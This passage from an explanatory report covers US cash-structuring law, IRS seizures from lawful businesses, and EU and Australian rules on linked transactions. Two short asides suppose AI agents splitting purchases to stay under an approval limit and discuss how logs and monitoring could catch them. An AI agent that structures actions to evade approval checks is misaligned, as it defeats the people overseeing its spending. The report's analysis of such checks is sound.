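The government replied that nobody structures cash innocently. Ginsburg answered with the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week, hoping to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law also often allows people to split up transactions. In 1873 the Court had accepted that someone could write two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent duty on checks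 of $20 or more. And customers had little chance to learn that structuring was a crime, because in 1989 the Treasury had dropped the idea of making banks tell them.

Justice Blackmun wrote the dissent. He argued that ignorance of the law is normally no defence and that someone who sets out to evade a bank's report already has a bad enough purpose to be convicted. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken this view. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with a taxpayer who spreads gifts over two years. That taxpayer uses an allowance that is part of the tax system, but someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information it would have contained. He predicted that the majority's rule would make prosecution difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority thought that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's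 behaviour, as they did in other cases.

Blackmun's tax argument is good, but his argument about the business owner is less convincing. He doubted that the ban would apply to her if she had legitimate business reasons for her deposits. In Ginsburg's example, though, her reason was to avoid the report, and the government's lawyer had conceded that she could face prosecution.

### Congress's reply and the penalties

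Congress overturned the result on September 23, 1994, about eight months after the decision. It gave structuring its own penalty clause, now section 5324(d) of the U.S. Code, which omits the word "willfully". A prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and acted to evade it, but no longer has to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Ratzlaf's jury had already found both things the new law required. The business owner with her $9,500 deposits would also be guilty under it, and federal agents later seized money from lawful businesses that made similar deposits.

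The basic penalty for structuring is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years and the maximum fine doubles if the person breaks another federal law at the same time, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Under the general federal limits for serious crimes, the doubled maximum fine is $500,000 for an individual and $1 million for an organisation.

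This higher tier is itself a cumulative limit, with a much longer window than the bank's. If the structuring itself counts as the illegal activity, someone who split $27,000 into three deposits every month would reach $108,000 in the fourth month. No bank would have had to add up those twelve deposits, but a prosecutor can, though only after proving what they were for.

The 1994 version of the offence would also be easier to adapt to AI agents than the version applied in *Ratzlaf*, because an agent's log is more likely to contain evidence that it was avoiding a limit than that it knew of a separate rule against splitting. But section 5324 applies to persons, so anyone drafting a similar ban for agents would still have to decide whether the operator is responsible for a purpose that appears only in the agent's log.

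### What the reports cost and who uses them

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023 and about 167 million over ten years, according to GAO. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of those 167 million through FinCEN's online portal during the same period. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. GAO found that in 2023, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

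These percentages are only a rough measure of use. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, which makes the percentages too high. Investigators can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, which makes the percentages too low. Older reports have had more time to be opened, yet by the end of fiscal year 2023 agencies had used the portal to open only 7.6% of the reports filed in 2014.

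FinCEN estimated that each report takes about eight minutes, and GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate a cost of about $3.40 per report. At that rate, the 20.9 million reports took 2.8 million hours and cost about $71 million. Many banks thought this far too low, since managers and compliance staff check reports before they go out, and some gave figures of between $10 and $81 per report. That would put the total between $209 million and $1.7 billion. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, Republican lawmakers put the cost of complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year (summarised by the law firm Orrick, 2026). Even at $81 each, cash reports would be about 3% of this, although the $81 may not include all the systems that banks need for aggregation.

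GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. It estimated that 96% had used cash reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that about 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose criminal investigators were among the heaviest users of cash reports, objected to GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without harm. In *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026), the IRS counts about a million searches of cash reports in fiscal year 2025. It also says that, of the investigations that began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, 9.2% started from a cash report and 89.3% from a suspicious activity report. So cash reports seem useful mainly for looking up people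 investigators already suspect.

The reports may also help in a way that the number opened does not measure. Many officials told GAO that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to detect by other means. Ratzlaf's visits to several banks were far more conspicuous than a single payment of $100,000 would have been. But lawful customers change their behaviour too. Bank staff described people who seemed uncomfortable giving personal details and then broke up a large transaction. Doing so may be a crime, and the bank must report them as suspicious.

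### A fixed threshold while prices rise

A threshold that stays at $10,000 covers more transactions as prices rise. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. A shop that took in $2,000 in cash a day in 1972 would have taken in about $14,600 in 2023 for the same goods, and its bank would have had to report the cash every day unless the shop qualified for an exemption. Many banks avoid exemptions for ordinary businesses because they find it cheaper and less risky to file the reports. By September 2026, the equivalent of the 1972 threshold was about $80,400, based on the consumer price index given in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026).

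The number of cash reports rose by 62% between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, from 12.9 million to 20.9 million. Inflation probably explains part of the rise. Banks' software has also become better than tellers at spotting transactions that belong together, which increases the number of reports, while people's greater use of cards reduces it. If the reporting threshold had kept pace with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. A threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023.

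Inflation also widens the reach of the structuring ban, because more ordinary sums come close to $10,000. In 2023 financial institutions filed more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports about possible structuring through transactions below the threshold. Some of the customers reported were presumably criminals, but others will have had daily takings that happened to be around $9,000.

Raising a threshold with prices preserves its original reach, which helps only if the original threshold was well suited to the transactions that matter. Since 1995, a separate rule has required banks to keep information on transfers of $3,000 or more. Gayed calculates that this threshold would need to be about $6,621 to have its original reach. In 2020, however, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering it to $250 for international transfers. FinCEN had studied about 2,000 suspicious activity reports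 with possible links to terrorist financing, and the median transfer in them was about $255. The agencies withdrew the proposal in November 2026.

FinCEN has also lowered the cash threshold for particular places. From April to September 2025, an order by FinCEN (2025) required money services businesses in parts of the southwestern border region to report cash transactions of more than $200. A replacement order raised the threshold to $1,000 and ran until March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules*. The structuring ban covers such orders too. While the $1,000 threshold applied, a customer who split $1,500 into two payments of $750 to avoid a report would have committed the same crime as Ratzlaf.

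### Proposals to raise the threshold

The general threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. A law passed at the start of 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report to Congress by January 2022, but the Treasury had not finished when GAO checked in 2024. In July 2026, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the thresholds (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). FinCEN's latest proposed rule on money laundering did not include a change to them.

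Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, telling lawmakers that the Treasury was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This would spare small local banks many reports on familiar businesses. But a customer with several banks might then have several thresholds, and a criminal would have a reason to use an old account or borrow someone else's.

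Bills in both houses of Congress would set a single, higher threshold of $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) describes the House version, H.R. 1799, which a House committee approved in January 2026. The other bill was introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025). Most law enforcement agencies oppose a higher threshold, and an estimated 76% told GAO that it would make crime harder to fight. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security added that it could become harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold.

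Another proposal, made in written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2026, would keep the cash report but end the requirement to add transactions together. The testimony also called for a review of the thresholds. Ending aggregation would save banks a good deal of work, but three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on one day would no longer lead to a cash report. The government would then depend entirely on the bank's suspicions and on proof of the customer's purpose.

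If the threshold were $30,000, the bank would not have to report the $27,000 even if the customer brought it all at once. By the Senate committee's reasoning about the $2,000, splitting it would not be a crime either. A customer with $31,000 would then be in the position the customer with $27,000 is in now.

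## Seizures from lawful businesses that made small deposits

Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Spirit Lake, Iowa, for 38 years. In May 2013 the IRS seized $32,820.56, all the money in the restaurant's bank account, because it believed she had split up her deposits to avoid cash reports. The IRS never charged her with a crime or alleged that the money came from one.

The government's evidence was the deposits. Techdirt's *IRS Drops Its Asset Forfeiture Case Against Owner Of Small, Cash-Only Restaurant* (2014) quotes court papers in which the government says the account received more than $315,000 in cash between April 2012 and February 2013, in about 55 deposits of no more than $10,000 each. The average was about $5,700, but the papers also describe larger deposits made close in time to smaller ones, which together would have required a report.

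Hinders gave two reasons for her small deposits. Frequent trips to the bank kept large sums out of the restaurant, according to the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that represented her. Her mother had also told her that smaller deposits were more convenient for the bank. The first reason is plainly innocent, but the second is harder to judge, because someone who keeps deposits small to save the bank from filling out a form also prevents a report. One of the Institute's lawyers argues in Procedurally Taxing's *IRS Seizure of Assets Using Anti-Structuring Laws* that Hinders lacked the intent the law requires. No court decided the point, because the government dropped the case in December 2014.

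### How the government can take money without a conviction

The IRS used civil forfeiture, a procedure in which the government sues property instead of a person, which is why cases have names like *United States v. $500,000 in United States Funds*. *Testimony of Kenneth A. Blanco* (2016), given to Congress on behalf of the Justice Department, explains the procedure. Before agents can seize money, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone structured it to avoid a report, the same standard of proof that a search warrant requires.

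An owner who wants to contest the seizure files a claim, and the government must then go to court and show that the money was more likely than not involved in a crime. It does not need a conviction, since no person is on trial, or proof of another crime, since structuring is itself a crime. If nobody files a claim, the government keeps the money without a court case. The law protects "innocent owners" who did not know about the illegal conduct or tried to stop it, but this is little help to an owner accused of making the deposits herself.

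IRS agents can seize only the money in an account, but they may generally take as much as the owner structured over time, so a year of small deposits can expose the whole balance. An owner could also stop contesting the case and ask for leniency, and the IRS would then start from a penalty of 10% of the structured sum. If all of Hinders's deposits counted, her penalty would have started at about $31,500, nearly everything she had in the account.

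When the government dropped Hinders's case, it said it had better uses for its limited resources and admitted no mistake. The dismissal left it free to sue again, so Judge Colloton (2016), writing for the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, held that she had not "substantially prevailed". She got her money back, but the government did not have to pay her lawyers.

### Paperwork, insurance and an accountant's advice

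In July 2014, the government seized $107,702.66 from Lyndon McLellan, who owned a convenience store in Fairmont, North Carolina. A bank teller had advised him to keep his deposits small because larger ones meant more paperwork, according to CStore Decisions' *C-Store Owner Incorrectly Targeted by Drug Law Gets Money Back* (2015). The government at first offered to return half, as the Institute reports in *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Convenience Store Owner* (2016). In May 2015, the government dropped the case, citing a new Justice Department policy. McLellan then contested the form of the dismissal because he had run up nearly $20,000 in lawyers' and accountants' fees. He did better than Hinders on this point, because the judge barred the government from bringing the case again, according to The Robesonian's *Judge Dismisses IRS Case Against Local Businessman*.

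Terry Dehko's supermarket near Detroit made small deposits because its insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, a limit that *Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman, 2015) describes as common for small businesses. The IRS seized $35,651, although the store had passed a routine tax audit, and Dehko waited almost a year to get the money back.

The Hirsch brothers, who supplied sweets and other goods to shops on Long Island, followed their accountant's advice to deposit less than $10,000 at a time. The IRS seized more than $446,000 from them in May 2012 and did not agree to return it until January 2015.

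All four businesses were clients of the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against civil forfeiture and presumably chose owners with sympathetic stories. Their cases show that the government could use the law against such owners, but not how often it did.

### What the auditors found in 301 investigations

Better evidence comes from TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). TIGTA, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, audits the IRS. Its auditors started with 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly for structuring. They drew a random sample of 306, dropped five that did not belong, and read the warrant papers, interview notes and settlements for the rest. In 23 investigations they could not tell where the money came from. The other 278 divided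 as follows:

| What the files showed | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source, no tax violation established | 231 | 83% |
| Legal source, tax violation established | 21 | 8% |
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |

The money therefore came from a legal source in 252 of the 278 investigations (91%). The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 owners in the first row.

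The 91% may include owners who had something to hide. TIGTA counted a source as legal if it found no evidence to the contrary, and in most of the 231 investigations it found no sign that the IRS had looked for a tax crime. The auditors thought some of the deposit patterns suggested tax avoidance. Of 229 owners whose interviews they read, 39 acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government, including one who hoped to avoid an audit.

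The auditors also examined how agents persuaded judges to approve the seizures. They had usable papers for 235 investigations. In 209 of these, agents listed transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 203 they listed transactions on consecutive days. But 68 of the lists also included transactions above $10,000, which would be unusual for someone trying to avoid a report. Agents questioned the owner beforehand and used the answers in only six of the 235 investigations.

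Most interviews took place after the seizure, often on the same day. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to staying below $10,000 on purpose. This is the audit's best evidence in the IRS's favor. The pattern of small deposits was a fair guide to whether people were deliberately staying under the threshold, even though it rarely led investigators to another crime.

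The admissions also have weaknesses. Agents told only five of the 229 owners about rights such as the right to remain silent, and often did not mention the seizure until the end of the interview. An owner with Dehko's insurance policy could truthfully admit to both facts without having tried to avoid a report. Owners gave explanations of this kind in 54 interviews, and the IRS could have checked them, but in 43 of those cases TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation. Another 30 owners gave reasons such as a friend's advice or the trouble of filling in forms. TIGTA called these reasonable too, although avoiding the form because it is a nuisance comes close to what the law forbids.

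Only one of the 252 owners whose money was legal pursued her case until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 investigations, the government agreed not to prosecute as part of a settlement, which gave owners a strong reason to settle. Results varied widely, even within one IRS field office. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 seized from it. A gun dealer got back $450,000 of the $500,000 taken from him, despite evidence that he had structured deposits to avoid a tax audit.

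### The Institute's count

In a report published by the Institute for Justice, Carpenter and Salzman used IRS data to count 2,501 seizures for suspected structuring between 2005 and 2012, worth $242.6 million in total. Half were for less than about $34,000. The yearly number rose from 114 to 639.

These seizures probably involved far fewer than 2,501 owners. For fiscal year 2012, TIGTA counted 513 assets that the IRS had seized through civil forfeiture in 241 investigations. One investigation can cover several accounts, and the Institute's figure seems closer to a count of accounts than of investigations.

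The two sources also appear to disagree about how many cases involved only structuring. Carpenter and Salzman put the share at just over a third of seizures, while TIGTA put it at 83% of investigations. Carpenter and Salzman relied on what the IRS said it suspected when it seized the money, whereas TIGTA relied on the evidence eventually in the case files. If both are right, agents often suspected another crime that they never established. But the periods overlap only slightly, so part of the gap may reflect a change in the cases the IRS chose.

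The sources agree more closely on the share of the money that the IRS kept. The Institute found that the IRS kept slightly more than half of what it seized. The split was almost the same in TIGTA's sample, where the IRS kept $28.3 million and returned $26.1 million.

### Why a pattern test flags mostly lawful people

A fairly accurate test for suspicious deposits can still flag mostly lawful people, because they far outnumber those who break the law. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 businesses deposit cash and 1% of them split their deposits to avoid reports. Suppose also that a test for repeated deposits just below $10,000 flags 90% of the businesses that do this and 5% of the rest.

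| Business | Number | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Splits cash to avoid reports | 1,000 | 900 |
| Has other reasons for its deposits | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged businesses, about 15%, are avoiding reports. If one in ten of those 900 is also hiding another crime, then 90 of the 5,850 are doing both.

The result changes a good deal if investigators also ask bank staff whether the customer ever took cash back on hearing about the report. If that is true of half the flagged evaders but only 1% of the other flagged businesses, 450 evaders and about 50 others remain, so 90% of the remaining suspects are avoiding reports. IRS agents sometimes collected such evidence. Of the 235 sets of papers, 93 record interviews with bank employees, which may help explain why so many owners later admitted to staying below $10,000.

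A company that checked its AI agents for orders just below a $500 approval limit would also flag legitimate purchases, as the IRS flagged lawful deposits, since many ordinary goods cost about $480. But the company could read an agent's logged reasoning before freezing its account, whereas the IRS usually heard the owner's reasons only after it had taken the money.

### Why the government wanted a ban without a second crime

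Someone who avoids a cash report may leave investigators unable to prove the crime behind the money. If prosecutors had to prove that crime before they could punish the structuring, the ban would be least effective against the people who hid their crimes best. It would also add little where prosecutors could already convict someone of drug dealing or fraud.

Blanco gave the example of funnel accounts, which criminal groups use to move money across the country. Couriers deposit cash in one region, often in sums below the threshold, and others withdraw it elsewhere. The account activity often does not reveal the underlying crime, so structuring may be the only charge available. He also cited the case of Abdurahman Alamoudi, whom the government arrested in 2003 for prohibited dealings with Libya and charged with structuring, among other crimes. In custody, Alamoudi admitted his part in a plot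 to assassinate Saudi Arabia's de facto ruler.

Blanco stressed that the government has to prove intent in civil cases too, and presented civil forfeiture as a middle course between doing nothing and making someone a felon. The IRS also said it seized money first because an owner who learned of the investigation could move it.

I think this is a good argument for banning structuring in its own right and for investigating people who seem to do it, but a weaker one for keeping a restaurant's money when agents have found no other crime. In Alamoudi's case, the useful information came from an arrest and a prosecution. The risk that money will disappear justifies holding it only while agents check the owner's explanation. Law enforcement also had a financial interest in the outcome. Of the $57.5 million that the government kept from civil structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, it shared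 44% with other agencies, mostly state and local ones that had taken part in the investigations.

### The reforms of 2014 to 2019

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced internally that it would stop seizing structured money from legal sources unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The *New York Times* published an article on the seizures eight days later. In March 2015 the Justice Department adopted a similar policy, which ended McLellan's case. Before a seizure, prosecutors generally had to bring criminal charges or show probable cause of another federal crime. Otherwise, a senior official had to decide personally that the seizure served a compelling purpose.

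Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. They had already fallen from 241 in 2012, so the policy does not account for the whole decline. Starting in June 2016, the IRS also wrote to about 1,860 owners, inviting them to ask for their money back. It returned more than $9.9 million to 174 of them, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*.

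Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigations, maintained that his agents had never broken the law. In a reply to TIGTA, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he pointed out that the Bank Secrecy Act treats legal and illegal money alike. TIGTA agreed that the law allowed the seizures but objected that the IRS's own manual described the forfeiture programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises.

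The new limit was only a policy, so later IRS leaders could have withdrawn it. Congress wrote the limit into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. By then structuring accounted for about 0.5% of IRS seizures, down from more than 25% in 2012. The Act restricts what the IRS may seize, but splitting up lawful money to avoid a report is still a crime.

### When a bank should report deposits near $10,000

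The reforms did not change what banks had to report, and teams of investigators had used suspicious activity reports to find many of these cases. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), a bank must file such a report for transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to avoid a cash report. A cautious bank could treat a series of deposits near $10,000 as sufficient reason for suspicion.

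In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not report transactions merely for being close to the threshold. Under the guidance, published by NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, a bank needs some information that the customer is trying to avoid a report. Banks also no longer have to make a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. A Treasury official, John Hurley, had criticised the time and money that banks spent reporting such data on legitimate businesses, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

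The regulators described this as a clarification that did not change the legal requirements, while Money Laundering Watch's *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) calls it a notable departure from earlier practice. Both can be right, because banks may have been reporting more than the law required. A bank whose customer deposits $9,000 in takings every evening no longer has to report her for the amounts alone. The bank must still report her if she counts out $10,400, hears about the form and takes $500 back.

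## Linked transactions in European and international rules

International standards and European Union law require a business to treat several transactions as one if they appear to be linked, whatever the customer intended. US law bans spreading cash transactions over several days only if the purpose is to avoid a report.

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body in which governments agree on measures against money laundering. Recommendation 10 of its 2012 standards covers the checks that banks and other financial institutions make on their customers. A bank has to identify anyone who opens an account or makes a large occasional transaction, such as changing money without being a regular customer. FATF's interpretive note sets the threshold for occasional transactions at 15,000 US dollars or euros, whether the customer reaches it in a single operation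 or in several that appear to be linked.

A customer who crosses this threshold has to identify herself, but the bank has to send the government a report only if something seems suspicious. The note doesn't define "linked" or give a time window. FATF's recommendations are not law, so each country has to settle both points when it writes rules to implement them.

### The EU's definition and thresholds

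*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) gives the European Union its first common definition of linked transactions. Transactions are linked if, within a certain period, they have the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or if they share "other relevant characteristics". The quoted phrase could cover almost anything, and the regulation does not specify how long the period is.

The regulation applies from July 10, 2027, except to football agents and clubs, which have two more years. It covers banks and other financial firms, casinos, lawyers, estate agents, dealers in gold and others. They must check a customer at the start of any lasting business relationship, whatever the amount. For other transactions, they must check the customer if the amount reaches a threshold, either in one transaction or in several linked ones.

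| Transaction | Threshold | What the business must do |
|---|---|---|
| Most occasional transactions | €10,000 | Full check |
| Transfer of funds through a bank or similar firm | €1,000 | Full check |
| Crypto transaction | €1,000 | Full check, and an identity check even below the threshold |
| Cash transaction | €3,000 | At least an identity check |
| Gambling stakes or winnings | €2,000 | Full check |

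In a full check, the business verifies the customer's identity, finds out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, looks into the purpose of the transaction and consults sanctions lists. If it cannot complete the check, it generally has to refuse the transaction and consider reporting the customer. A business that suspects money laundering must make the check whatever the amount, so a customer who splits a payment in a way that looks suspicious may be checked well below the threshold.

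A separate article bars anyone who trades in goods or provides services from accepting or paying more than €10,000 in cash, whether in one operation or in several that appear to be linked. Member states may set lower limits. The limit does not apply to sales between private individuals or to cash that customers deposit at a bank, although the bank must report deposits above €10,000 to the national agency that analyses such reports. A restaurant owner like Carole Hinders could therefore deposit any amount of takings without breaking the limit. Under the regulation, banks should not treat large deposits as suspicious by default.

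The cash limit replaces an earlier attempt to make ordinary dealers check their customers. Under a 2015 directive, dealers in goods had to follow anti-money-laundering rules if they handled cash payments above €10,000. The European Union concluded that this had failed because dealers understood the rules poorly, authorities supervised them too little, and few reports came in. A flat limit is easier to understand, but dealers still have to judge whether several payments appear to be linked, and those who misunderstood the old duty may well misjudge this too.

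### The draft criteria for linking payments

The regulation left the details to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), published for comment in February, goes through the definition element by element.

For origin and destination, a business must consider whether the same person or company makes or receives the payments. If it has the information, it must also consider whether different customers are connected. Customers may be connected because they are relatives or business partners, belong to the same corporate group, act together, use the same intermediary or share digital infrastructure, such as an internet address or a device. For purpose, the business must consider whether the payments belong to the same purchase, which a shared invoice, order or booking number would suggest.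 The draft expressly includes payment by instalments.

Payments with "other relevant characteristics" include those that form part of a series, move money in a circle or can go through only after an earlier payment is complete. They also include similar payments that a customer spreads over several branches or agents of the same business, and payments within one loyalty programme.

AMLA's *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) explains that linking transactions is meant to stop criminals from getting around the thresholds by structuring. Under these criteria, a business needs to look only at the payments and at what it knows about the people making them, so it never has to decide whether a customer is trying to avoid the thresholds.

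Most businesses would have to consider transactions within a "short timeframe", whose length depends on the size, risks and nature of the business. Currency exchange offices, firms that send money abroad and some crypto services would have to consider a rolling period of one month, because supervisors had found that these firms differed in how they linked transactions.

A rolling month is harder to get around than a calendar month. If a customer changes €1,200 in cash on each of March 20, April 2 and April 15, the calendar totals are €1,200 for March and €2,400 for April, both below the €3,000 threshold for an identity check. But a rolling month from March 20 to April 19 includes all three transactions, for a total of €3,600. The US daily total has the same weakness as a calendar month.

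The same customer would also meet a test based on frequency. In these sectors, three transactions within any 12 months count towards a business relationship, which requires a full check however small the sums. A customer who makes more, smaller payments to stay under the limit on amounts is therefore more likely to reach the limit on the number of transactions.

AMLA stresses that meeting one of these criteria does not automatically make transactions linked, and that transactions may be linked without meeting any of them. The regulation's definition takes precedence, which leaves much to the judgement of each business and its supervisor.

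On October 1, 2026, AMLA announced that it had sent a final draft to the European Commission, which must adopt the standards before they can take effect. AMLA may have changed the criteria in response to comments. The final draft proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force. If they still enter into force twenty days after publication, as the February draft provided, the EU would have to publish them by about December 21, 2026 for them to apply from the same day as the regulation. If it publishes them later, businesses will have to work with the definition alone until the standards apply.

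### Four payments of €3,000 to a gold dealer

Suppose a customer pays a gold dealer €3,000 in cash on four occasions over several weeks. Each payment is below the €10,000 limit on cash payments. If the payments are linked, they total €12,000, which is more than the dealer may accept in cash, and the dealer must also carry out a full check.

The easiest case is a €12,000 bracelet sold on one invoice, which the customer pays in four equal weekly instalments. The payer and the purchase are the same, and all the payments fall within three weeks. It makes no difference if she pays weekly because she receives her wages weekly. After the third payment the dealer has taken €9,000 in cash and can accept only €1,000 more, so she has to pay the other €2,000 by card or bank transfer.

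At the other extreme, four strangers each buy a €3,000 gold bar from the same dealer. Every payment the dealer receives has the same destination, so the dealer has to judge from other facts whether these purchases are linked.

| Fact | Suggests one payment of €12,000 | Suggests four payments of €3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | One customer, or relatives or friends who come in together | Customers with no known connection |
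| Purpose | One order or invoice, including instalments | Separate orders, each placed after the customer had paid for the last |
| Goods | One bracelet, or four bars that the customer reserved together | Different items that she chose on different visits |
| Interval | Days or a few weeks | Many months |

The difficult cases combine facts from both columns. Say a customer buys an identical €3,000 gold bar every Friday for four weeks. Each bar is a separate purchase with its own invoice, but the payer and the goods are the same and the payments look like a series. If she told the dealer on the first Friday that she wanted four bars, the dealer should probably treat them as one purchase. If she is putting her savings into gold and decides each week whether to buy another bar, the case for treating the payments as separate is stronger, though the regularity of her visits still counts against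 it. Under the draft, a careful dealer could defend either linking these payments or treating them as separate.

The interval between payments can also change the result. No fixed window applies to gold dealers, but suppose the rolling month from the currency exchange rules did. Four weekly payments of €3,000 would all fall within a month and total €12,000. If the payments were two weeks apart, no month would contain more than three, and the highest total would be €9,000. This would be an odd result for the bracelet, since the invoice shows the full price from the start. A flexible period avoids it, but the customer then cannot know in advance how long the dealer will keep counting payments.

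AMLA's draft covers customer checks and expressly leaves out the cash limit, so the only test for whether the dealer can accept the fourth payment in cash is whether the payments "appear to be linked". AMLA's criteria are an obvious guide, but a court would not have to follow them.

### Recognising a customer before identifying her

Each €3,000 cash payment reaches the threshold for an identity check, so the gold dealer should at least have the customer's name from the first visit, unless the country already limits cash payments to €3,000 or less.

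If she pays €2,900 each time instead, no single payment requires an identity check. Two linked payments would, because they total €5,800, and four would exceed the cash limit, at €11,600. But the dealer has to recognise her before linking the payments, and may not have taken her name. A dealer with one small shop may remember her face, but staff across a chain of twenty shops probably won't.

AMLA deals with this only in part. A business must use information that it has or should have, but it does not have to ask customers for more just to find links. The draft suggests that a business's internal procedures could include identifying customers. This would solve the problem, but it would mean checking people whose transactions are below the threshold. For furniture dealers and most other shops, which have no general duty to identify customers, the cash limit depends largely on what staff happen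 to notice.

The words "should have" still make the EU rule somewhat stricter than the US aggregation rule, which depends on what the bank knows. Under the EU rule, a money transfer firm that must by law record each payee's name cannot excuse itself by never looking at them.

### Australia's rule on purpose

Australia, like the United States, requires reports of large cash transactions and bans structuring. *Reporting structuring*, from the country's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, explains how the agency interpreted the law until reforms took effect on March 31, 2026. Businesses had to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. Splitting such a transaction to avoid the report was a crime, and a business that suspected structuring had to file a separate suspicious matter report.

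This duty arose only if the business had reasonable grounds to suspect that avoiding the report was the customer's "sole or dominant purpose" in splitting the money. An Australian bank that accepted Terry Dehko's insurance limit as the main reason for his supermarket's small deposits would therefore not have had to report structuring, even if he also wanted to avoid the paperwork.

AUSTRAC gives the example of Cerise, who deposits A$4,000 in cash at her bank and returns later the same day with A$7,000. The next day she buys a bank cheque with A$6,500 in cash and deposits another A$9,000. Her known income comes mainly from social security. The bank collects more information about her, suspects structuring and reports it.

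The daily totals are A$11,000 and A$15,500, so a US bank would have filed a cash report on each day for the same amounts in dollars. AUSTRAC's example instead relies on the bank's suspicion, which the amounts and the customer's low income together justify better than the amounts alone would. The suspicion could still be wrong, since she might have sold a car to several relatives who each paid a share. That suspicion is enough for a report, but a prosecutor would need better evidence.

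In another example, a casino customer named Ivan buys A$8,000 in chips with cash at the cashier's desk and another A$8,000 at a blackjack table. After playing briefly, he has A$17,500 in chips, which he cashes in two parts of A$8,500 and A$9,000. The casino's monitoring system detects a change in his gambling, and staff then examine the transactions. An EU casino would not have to wait for suspicion, because each chip purchase is well above the EU's €2,000 threshold at any recent exchange rate.

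### What a link test gains and what it costs

A link test lets the gold dealer refuse the fourth cash payment without knowing anything about the customer's motives. A ban on structuring mostly punishes a transaction after it has happened, and a prosecutor would have to prove those motives.

Mistakes under a link test also do customers less harm than mistakes about structuring. If a dealer wrongly links four purchases, the customer shows her passport or pays part of the price by card. When the IRS mistook small deposits for structuring, owners could lose everything in their accounts for months or years. The woman with the bracelet has done nothing wrong, and the EU rule does not require anyone to suggest otherwise. I think a link test is a good basis for asking questions or stopping a payment, but a poor one for punishing customers, because it is designed to catch even people with innocent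 reasons.

The mild consequences also make it a weak deterrent. The regulation penalizes only people acting in a professional capacity for breaking the EU cash limit, so a dealer risks a penalty for accepting €12,000 but a private customer risks none for offering it. If one dealer refuses her, she can try another. The criteria cover payments to different branches and agents of one business, but a dealer cannot know what she paid a competitor. A link test would therefore miss payments of €3,000 to each of four dealers, whereas the US ban on structuring covers sums split among any number of banks.

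Businesses mainly object to the uncertainty. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026) asks for criteria that serve as risk indicators instead of triggering duties automatically. AMLA's draft already makes clear that no criterion is automatic. But a bank that must "take into account" a shared address may have to justify itself to a supervisor whenever it decides not to link two payments, and may find it safer to link them. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL (2026), wants duties to depend on meaningful connections between transactions rather than purely technical ones. Accountancy Europe complains in its *AMLA consultation* (2026) that the draft is better suited to financial firms that carry out transactions than to professions that sell services.

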